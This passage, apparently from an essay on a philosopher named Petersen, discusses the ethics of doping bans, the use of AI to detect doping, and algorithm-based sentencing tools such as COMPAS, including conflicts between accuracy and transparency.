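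Differences in how strongly athletes respond to doping also matter to Petersen's own case. Some defenders of a ban argue that doping is self-defeating because, if everyone dopes, no one gains an advantage and everyone runs the health risks. In *Are You Game–Theoretically?* (2022), Petersen answers that doping can have benefits apart from winning, and that athletes who respond strongly do gain on the others. The second point refutes the claim that doping gives no one a competitive advantage, but it also gives athletes who respond weakly a good reason to want a ban, since they would run the same risks and fall further behind.

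The second version concerns money. *Neurostimulation, doping, and the spirit of sport* accepts that tDCS is reasonably affordable, since a device costs around $600, much less than a pressure chamber, but questions whether money is all that matters to fairness. Rich countries could also spend far more than $600 on experts who know how to use the device. The unfairness would then come from unequal support, which is already common in sport through coaching and equipment.

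John William Devine, a philosopher who defends restrictions on doping, argues in *Against Doping in Sport*, however, that existing unfairness does not justify adding more. That seems right, but he concedes in a footnote that this argument is an unstable basis for a ban, because a sport could allow doping and reduce some other unfairness instead. For example, a federation could lend out the devices.

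The third version is that athletes should not benefit from advantages that do not come from their own training. Taken literally, this would rule out benefiting from being tall. It is more plausible as a claim about effort, which Erler discusses in *Neuro-doping and the value of effort in endurance sports*. If electrical brain stimulation made the last ten kilometres of a marathon feel easy, the runner would still have trained for months but would have avoided some of the effort that makes the race worth winning. That is a loss, but it is odd to call it unfair if every runner may use the same device.

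According to the fourth version, neuro-doping is unfair because everyone has to share its health care costs. This objection has nothing to do with who wins. The same reasoning would also count against rugby and downhill skiing, probably more strongly, and a levy on users could cover the costs.

### Excellence as a reason for a ban

Devine's main argument is that sports exist to test particular excellences, which an athlete displays only by reaching the result in the right way. Someone who cycles in a running race, for example, finishes sooner without running any better. This argument does not depend on fairness or health, so Devine thinks that sport may be right not to allow a drug even if it is safe, cheap and effective.

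On his view, doping can undermine these excellences in two ways. It can remove one of them from the "cluster" that a sport tests. Archers have to keep their hands steady under stress, and many train for years to do it, but beta-blockers slow a panicking archer's heart and steady the hand. Doping can also upset the balance between excellences. Steroids in rugby would make players bigger and collisions harder, so strength would count for more and evasive running for less.

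The archery example is a serious difficulty for Petersen. In 2010 he listed beta-blockers among the drugs that are not harmful if properly handled, so his health criterion would apparently let archers use them. He could say that archery's federation may forbid them as a rule of the game, just as marathon rules forbid bicycles. But then health would no longer be the only reason for banning a substance, and the federation would be relying on something like the spirit of sport.

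As Devine acknowledges, his argument does not justify WADA's list. It would require separate rules for each sport, and it is much weaker against EPO in cycling, where stamina is already central. Someone also has to decide what the right balance is. Legal weight training has presumably changed rugby a good deal, and if that was acceptable, Devine needs to explain why a similar change through drugs would not be.

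### Better detection and worse errors

Present anti-doping tests appear to miss most doping. *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* puts the share of positive tests at around 0.7–1.2%, while most estimates of how many athletes dope lie between 5% and 18%. This seems a good reason to use more accurate methods, including artificial intelligence if it can catch more of these athletes.

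Holmen, Petersen and Ryberg (2024) give two reasons for doubt in *Should we use AI to detect doping?*, which summarises their article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. One is that catching more dopers is better only if the rules against doping are morally defensible, which they think is far from clear. If EPO should be legal, a system that catches twice as many EPO users punishes twice as many people for something they should have been free to do.

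As an argument against enforcement, this is incomplete. Petersen himself wrote in 2012 that breaking the doping rules is cheating and, at least as a starting point, immoral. As long as a bad rule exists, athletes who obey it lose to those who secretly break it, and better detection protects those who obey. That protection has to be weighed against the unjust punishments, and the balance depends on how severe they are.

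Their other reason applies even if the rules are ideal. A doping test can make two kinds of error. A false positive flags a clean athlete as doped, and a false negative passes a doped athlete as clean. A system can make fewer errors in total and still do more harm, if it makes more of the worse kind. Here is an illustration with invented figures, in which a false positive is five times as bad as a false negative:

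| | System A | System B |
|---|---:|---:|
| False positives | 10 | 40 |
| False negatives | 90 | 30 |
| Total errors | 100 | 70 |
| Moral cost | 140 | 230 |

If a false positive is five times as bad as a false negative, the weighted error total is 10 × 5 + 90 = 140 for A and 40 × 5 + 30 = 230 for B. Moving from A to B catches 60 more dopers but wrongly flags 30 more clean athletes, so B is worse whenever a false positive is more than twice as bad as a false negative.

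A false positive may well be worse than a false negative, because a clean athlete who is banned can lose a career, an income and a reputation. But a false negative also harms clean athletes, since an undetected doper can push every clean rival down a place. Better detection may also deter doping, an effect the table doesn't include. The ratio of five therefore needs a defence, and it may differ between a lifetime ban and a short suspension.

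The argument would fail against a system that reduced both kinds of error. System B might become such a system if it flagged only the most suspicious cases. If that lowered its false positives to 10 and raised its false negatives to 60, its weighted total of errors would be 110, and it would do better than A whatever the ratio between the two weights.

A second test could also defeat the argument. Suppose the AI only selects athletes for a laboratory test, which clears every clean athlete and catches every doper the AI has flagged. With no false positives, the costs fall to 90 for A and 30 for B. The second test doesn't have to be perfect. If it clears nine out of ten of the wrongly flagged athletes, the costs are 95 for A and 50 for B. But it does have to be reasonably independent of the AI, because a test that made the same mistakes would not clear the athletes the AI had wrongly flagged.

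The protection this gives also depends on what happens between the tests. An extra blood sample is a minor nuisance, but a public accusation or a suspension before the Olympics may do lasting damage even if the athlete is later cleared. *Integrating Advanced Metabolomics and Machine Learning for Anti-Doping in Human Athletes* warns of small and unbalanced datasets, and raises the question of whether the developer, the data provider or the governing body should be responsible when an athlete is wrongly flagged. Petersen discusses ethical guidelines, one proposed way of dealing with such problems, in *You Need Guidance?*.

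## Artificial intelligence in sentencing and conflicts between values

In 2014 Petersen asked whether retributivists can justify punishing one offender more harshly than another just because the first is predicted to be more dangerous. His work on sentencing algorithms grew out of this question.

### Punishment for what an offender might do

Consequentialists, who judge punishment by its effects, have no objection in principle to giving a dangerous person a longer sentence, since this may prevent crimes. Most retributivists do object, because it is hard to see how anyone can deserve punishment for something they have not done. Petersen examined the views of two retributivists who disagree with the majority, the British philosopher Antony Duff and the American legal scholar Stephen Morse.

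Duff's argument covers only persistent, violent offenders, who he says deserve to lose the right to be presumed harmless because their repeated attacks show utter disregard for the community's values. Petersen replies that persistence is a poor guide to danger. Persistent offenders tend to be older, and older offenders tend to be less dangerous, so some persistent offenders are less dangerous than some first-time offenders. Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway on 22 July 2011, would not count as persistent because he had committed no violent crime before, even though he had spent years preparing the attacks.

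Duff could drop persistence and require only the disregard. But two men who had shown the same disregard would then deserve the same punishment, even if one were 25 and likely to reoffend and the other 70 and frail, so the prediction would not affect what either deserves. Duff might answer that losing the presumption merely *permits* the state to act on a prediction. That answer is coherent, but it justifies the extra years by the crimes they prevent, which is a consequentialist reason.

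Morse argued, roughly, that dangerous people who fail to control the danger they pose are already acting recklessly and deserve punishment for that. This at least bases their punishment on something they have done, but a high risk score based on youth and unemployment is not evidence of recklessness. Morse also opposed using such predictions more widely, because too many people would lose their liberty.

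Petersen concluded that both arguments have several shortcomings. Retributivists could instead hold that desert sets only an upper limit on punishment. A judge could then give shorter sentences to offenders who are unlikely to reoffend, without punishing anyone more than they deserve. For these retributivists, as for consequentialists, the accuracy of the predictions matters a great deal.

### COMPAS and its successors

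Petersen uses the term "algorithm-based sentencing" for software that predicts the risk that an offender will reoffend, in order to support the judge, who still decides the sentence. *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges* (Petersen, 2021) describes how the algorithm weighs information such as the offender's age, criminal record, job, income, housing and family status.

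His main example is COMPAS, a tool from the American company Northpointe (now Equivant). He describes it as used across the United States to help decide which defendants are too dangerous to release on bail. Bail is decided before trial, but courts have also used COMPAS at sentencing. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed this in the case of Eric Loomis, although he could not examine how the tool had scored him. The court also ruled that a score must not determine the sentence. Northpointe kept the details of its scoring secret to protect its business, and critics claimed that the tool was biased against African Americans.

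Such tools have since spread. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026) describes AI as increasingly embedded in the criminal justice system. *Man and machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) discusses its use in pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions, where people still worry about transparency, reliability and accountability. According to FAIR-PReSONs, a European research project, the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices exempt tools that support a human-led risk assessment.

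Newer systems can also propose sentences. The pilot study *Comparing AI and Human judges* tested large language models on real criminal cases and found a strong correlation between their sentences and those of the courts. This shows that the models can imitate judges, which is good only if the judges' sentences were right. Ryberg argues in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* that algorithms trained on past sentences face serious problems if those sentences were not ideal.

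### What guidelines are good for

By one count that Petersen cites, companies, governments and scholars published more than 70 sets of ethical guidelines or recommendations for AI in 2017 and 2018. Most list similar values, including accuracy, privacy, non-discrimination and transparency. Petersen understands transparency as the degree to which people can know what information an algorithm uses and how the algorithm weighs it.

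He thinks such guidelines have two main advantages. They can serve as a checklist, so that a ministry buying software does not forget about privacy. They also give people material for critical discussion, since anyone working out whether a tool complies has to think about whether its use is acceptable.

Guidelines can also be abused. A company may pick whichever principles justify what it already does ("ethics shopping"), or make superficial changes to look more ethical than it is ("ethical whitewashing"). Petersen mostly leaves these problems to others, but mentions that the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposes a shared public standard to counter ethics shopping, and transparency and education to counter whitewashing.

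The second remedy makes transparency more important than its place on the list suggests. If a company may keep its algorithm secret, outsiders find it harder to check whether the tool respects the other values. They can still check some things from the results, such as how often its predictions were right. But an offender who suspects that the tool has used a wrong date of birth, or has counted his religion against him, needs more than overall error rates to find out.

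### Three kinds of conflict

Petersen is more interested in value conflicts, which remain a problem even when everyone uses the guidelines honestly. In a value conflict, complying with one value means violating another. He thinks few scholars of AI ethics have discussed such conflicts in any detail. He distinguishes three kinds, although the first arises within a single value.

**Conceptual conflicts** are between interpretations of one value. For example, direct discrimination, as Petersen uses the term, involves a negative attitude towards a group, such as hostility or neglect, while indirect discrimination does not require one. COMPAS did not use race as an input, but it used features such as low income, unemployment and housing in high-crime areas, and as a result predicted reoffending for more African Americans than European Americans. It may therefore discriminate indirectly but not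 directly. Specifying which kind of discrimination is meant tells people what to look for, although it is still hard to find out what attitudes a developer had.

**Internal conflicts** are between two values in the same guidelines. One of Petersen's examples is an algorithm that openly discriminates against women, and so satisfies transparency but violates non-discrimination. By his own definition this is not really a conflict, because the developer could remove the discrimination and keep the algorithm transparent. His better example is an algorithm whose workings are partly unknown but which leads to less racist and sexist sentences than judges reach without it. If no transparent algorithm would do as well, the court has to give up some transparency or accept more discriminatory sentences.

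**External conflicts** are between a value in the guidelines and one outside them. Suppose the guidelines don't mention the well-being of victims, and a tool respects privacy, transparency and non-discrimination but recommends bail for many people who then commit crimes. Petersen says he made up this case to illustrate a logical possibility, since real guidelines usually mention harm. In his experience on ethical councils, such a conflict easily becomes an internal one, because the people who wrote the guidelines can agree to add the missing value.

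Petersen argues that a rule against using AI whenever values conflict would probably mean never using it at all. This is a good objection to a general ban but not to a narrower one. The Center for Justice Innovation, an American organisation, advises against using AI in decisions that could drastically change the course of a person's life, which would leave many other uses. But the narrower ban does not avoid the conflict. If judges predict worse than the software, a court that rejects the software gives up accuracy, and some offenders will stay in prison longer as a result.

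### An accurate tool with a secret

Petersen's central case, which he calls the accuracy vs transparency case, has four assumptions:

- Judges who use the tool predict reoffending more accurately than judges who do not.
- Nobody outside the company knows which features the tool uses or how it weighs them.
- The company will not spend time developing and selling the tool if it has to disclose this.
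- No equally accurate and more transparent tool is available.

If all four are true, a court cannot fully satisfy both values. But Petersen distinguishes genuine conflicts from superficial ones, which disappear once we specify the values, and he says that even this conflict might be superficial. Transparency may not require that *everyone* can see all the features. If it were enough for a court-appointed expert and the defence lawyer to inspect the tool confidentially, the company could keep its secret from competitors.

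The fourth assumption is doubtful for COMPAS. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a rule using only two features, age and the number of previous convictions, was as accurate as COMPAS, which has 137. Anyone can understand such a rule. If their result holds in general, American courts have accepted secrecy without getting more accurate predictions. Petersen's case is still a useful test of what to do when the assumptions are true, but a court should check them before concluding that it faces a dilemma.

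In *Sentencing and the Conflict Between Algorithmic Accuracy and Transparency*, Ryberg and Petersen (2022) first argue that a conflict between accuracy and transparency need not be a genuine ethical conflict. For example, the extra accuracy may not be worth having. If a state punishes far too harshly, a tool that identifies more candidates for extra years in prison may do no good, much as better doping tests may do no good if the doping rules are indefensible.

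They also argue that a genuine conflict can sometimes be resolved without a trade-off. In an invented example, a secret tool makes the right prediction for 700 of 1,000 offenders and an open one for only 650. But if offenders who can see their data get 60 of the open tool's wrong predictions corrected, it ends up with 710 right. In Petersen's case, the company objects to disclosure only because it would lose money, so a state could also pay it to publish its algorithm.

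### Are judges any more transparent?

Their chapter appeared in a collection on sentencing and AI edited by Ryberg and Julian Roberts. In the same collection, the legal philosopher Vincent Chiao asks whether human judges are more transparent than algorithms. A judge cannot list every influence on a sentence either. Psychological research suggests that people overlook this. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think we demand explanations from algorithms partly because we wrongly believe we understand how humans decide (reported in Young 2022).

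Judges do give reasons, however, which offenders can challenge on appeal. In *Sentencing and Algorithmic Transparency*, Ryberg (2022) argues that valuing this practice does not necessarily commit one to wanting transparent algorithms, though he thinks there are strong reasons for algorithmic transparency and too little empirical research. Frej Klem Thomsen (2020) goes further in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, a draft for the same collection, rejecting the common worries about transparency, privacy and bias and arguing that well-designed software would get closer to the just sentence than human judges do.

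Chiao thinks we should compare algorithms with existing practice, not with an ideal that no court has ever met. Van Wingerden and Plesničar (2022) reply in their chapter in *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* that we cannot tell whether a change is an improvement without knowing which ideal we are trying to approach. This seems too strong in general. If an algorithm makes fewer mistakes than judges and is worse in no other way, it is an improvement whatever the ideal sentence may be. But the reply works when the algorithm is more accurate and less transparent, because we cannot learn from judges' current performance how much accuracy is worth a given loss of transparency.

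### Ranking the values

One way to settle a genuine conflict is to rank the values. Petersen models this approach on the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that the state may not violate basic liberties, such as freedom of speech, for the sake of other principles of justice. If accuracy ranked above transparency, the court should use the secret tool.

Petersen has found no detailed ranking of this kind for AI. The closest he found is a 2020 document in which the European Commission calls AI a means to human flourishing that also brings progress and innovation. He reads this as a hint that these three aims should take priority over values such as privacy. The ranking would still be incomplete, because it could not settle conflicts among the three aims, or between accuracy and transparency.

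This reading is rather strained. Saying that AI should serve human flourishing does not imply that it may violate privacy to do so. A ranking of values may also be possible even though nobody has worked one out. For sentencing, a legislator needs only a short ranking, perhaps with non-discrimination first and accuracy second.

A better objection is that strict rankings have implausible results. If accuracy always comes before transparency, the court must accept complete secrecy in return for one more correct prediction in 100,000. The legislator could avoid this by giving accuracy priority only when the difference is large, but deciding how large means weighing the two values after all.

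### One value to settle them all

Value monism is the view that there is only one basic value, which can settle all apparent conflicts. A utilitarian would choose whichever tool we can expect to maximize well-being, even if that violates transparency. Petersen grants that monism resolves every conflict in theory and is simpler and more coherent than its rivals.

Petersen discusses three problems. The first is that people disagree about what well-being is. The second is that most people care about several values and may not take guidelines seriously if they recognise only one. He partly answers this by arguing that popular morality has often been wrong, a point he also makes in defending the utilitarian principle of criminalization, and that a utilitarian can still include transparency and privacy as means to well-being. But he thinks the conflict then merely moves from basic values to instrumental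 ones. The third is that disagreement continues in practice, since utilitarians disagree about whether publishing an algorithm will increase well-being, and other people reject utilitarianism altogether.

If transparency and accuracy matter only as means, the conflict does move, but it also turns into the question of which tool makes people's lives go better, and researchers can study that. They might count the errors offenders correct, the crimes better predictions prevent and the extra months people spend in prison. The answer may be uncertain for a long time, but that does not mean there is none.

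Petersen's third problem also seems to apply to every view, since people disagree about which conflicts are irresolvable as much as they disagree about monism. He argues similarly against metaethical cognitivism, the view that moral claims can be true or false. Even if one side in a dispute about sentencing software is right, decision-makers may not know or accept which one it is. He discussed cognitivism only in a footnote in 2021, but made it the first of four strategies in *You Need Guidance?*, his 2025 chapter on guidelines for AI in doping detection. He rejected it along with ranking and monism, and kept his earlier conclusion.

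None of this contradicts his defence of that principle, because a utilitarian can believe both that well-being determines which decision is right and that officials will decide better if they consider several values.

### Accepting that some conflicts cannot be resolved

Petersen defends the remaining view, that some conflicts are irresolvable. On this view, choosing the accurate but secret tool in his case is morally neither better nor worse than choosing a less accurate but open one. He draws on the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who think that sometimes neither option is morally preferable, and on the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, who thinks that both options may be right.

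Hursthouse says that we must think very hard before concluding that a conflict is irresolvable rather than just difficult. Petersen asks whether that means an hour or ten papers, and admits that it is difficult to be precise. For a decision about AI, he thinks it is enough that society has ideally gone through a democratic process in which everyone affected has been heard and scholars, the public and parliament have discussed the values.

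Decision-makers then still need a policy. Petersen considers the political philosopher Will Kymlicka's suggestion that they balance the values, give each its due weight and check their recommendations against a full list of stakeholders and principles. Petersen finds "balancing" and "due weight" unclear, but thinks the procedure is better than reasoning without guidelines. He concludes that accepting irresolvable conflicts is the most realistic and least problematic strategy for real decisions, because it doesn't explain the conflict away and it gives some guidance in a deliberative democracy.

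Careful balancing can reveal which tool to choose only if one is morally better, and in that case the conflict was resolvable. The guidance therefore comes from the democratic procedure, which a utilitarian or a defender of ranking could also adopt.

Petersen also defends tossing a coin in some cases, because delay may be worse than either choice. His example is a choice between two options that would increase well-being equally, but for different people. A utilitarian would also accept a coin toss here, because the options are tied. The example doesn't show what to do when the options are good in different ways.

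Philosophers often test whether two options are tied by making one slightly better. Suppose the secret tool is right 70% of the time, the open one 65%, and neither seems the better choice. If they are tied, raising the secret tool's accuracy to 71% should make it better overall. If we still can't say which is better, they were not tied. The test gives a legislator a little guidance, although it cannot rule out that we are bad at comparing the options.

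The view is of some use to a legislator. A parliament that has heard the arguments may choose either tool without pretending that the other side was mistaken, and it has a reason to reduce what is lost, for example by requiring independent audits if it chooses the secret tool. The view is much less useful to a judge, who has one offender in court and cannot arrange a public debate. If each judge chose freely between the tools, similar offenders might get different sentences for no good reason, so the legislator should make a single choice for all courts.

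### The research centre at Roskilde

Petersen and Ryberg jointly manage the Center for Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence (CenCAI) until 2030. The Carlsberg Foundation's 2024 grant, *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, is worth DKK 21,168,131. Roskilde University calls the centre the first in the world to deal with the ethics of AI in criminal justice. Besides Holmen, its staff include Thomsen, two other postdocs and two PhD fellows.

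Some of the centre's questions follow directly from the 2021 paper, such as whether courts may ever use "black box" models, whose workings people cannot inspect. Others are new, including whether a robot judge could ever justifiably replace a human one, how AI might increase trust in the courts, and what could go wrong if populist governments introduce it. Petersen's own writing on AI is about particular uses, such as sentencing and doping detection, rather than risks from advanced AI in general.

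The publications that Roskilde University lists for the centre so far are by Ryberg alone, and some came out before the centre opened. Roskilde's research group for criminal justice ethics also lists his 2026 chapter on algorithms in sentencing, in a Cambridge handbook. He has prepared a seminar for the University of Copenhagen's *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence* series. It is about whether AI would reduce trust in the courts and how far a judge should trust AI.

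In a 2025 article, Ryberg asked when an algorithm performs well enough to replace a judge. Matching the sentences that judges give cannot be enough. If bias leads a judge to impose eight months where six would have been right, an algorithm that gives six months does better. But to know that six is right, we need a theory of how severely each crime should be punished, and Ryberg thinks penal ethicists have not yet developed one in enough detail.
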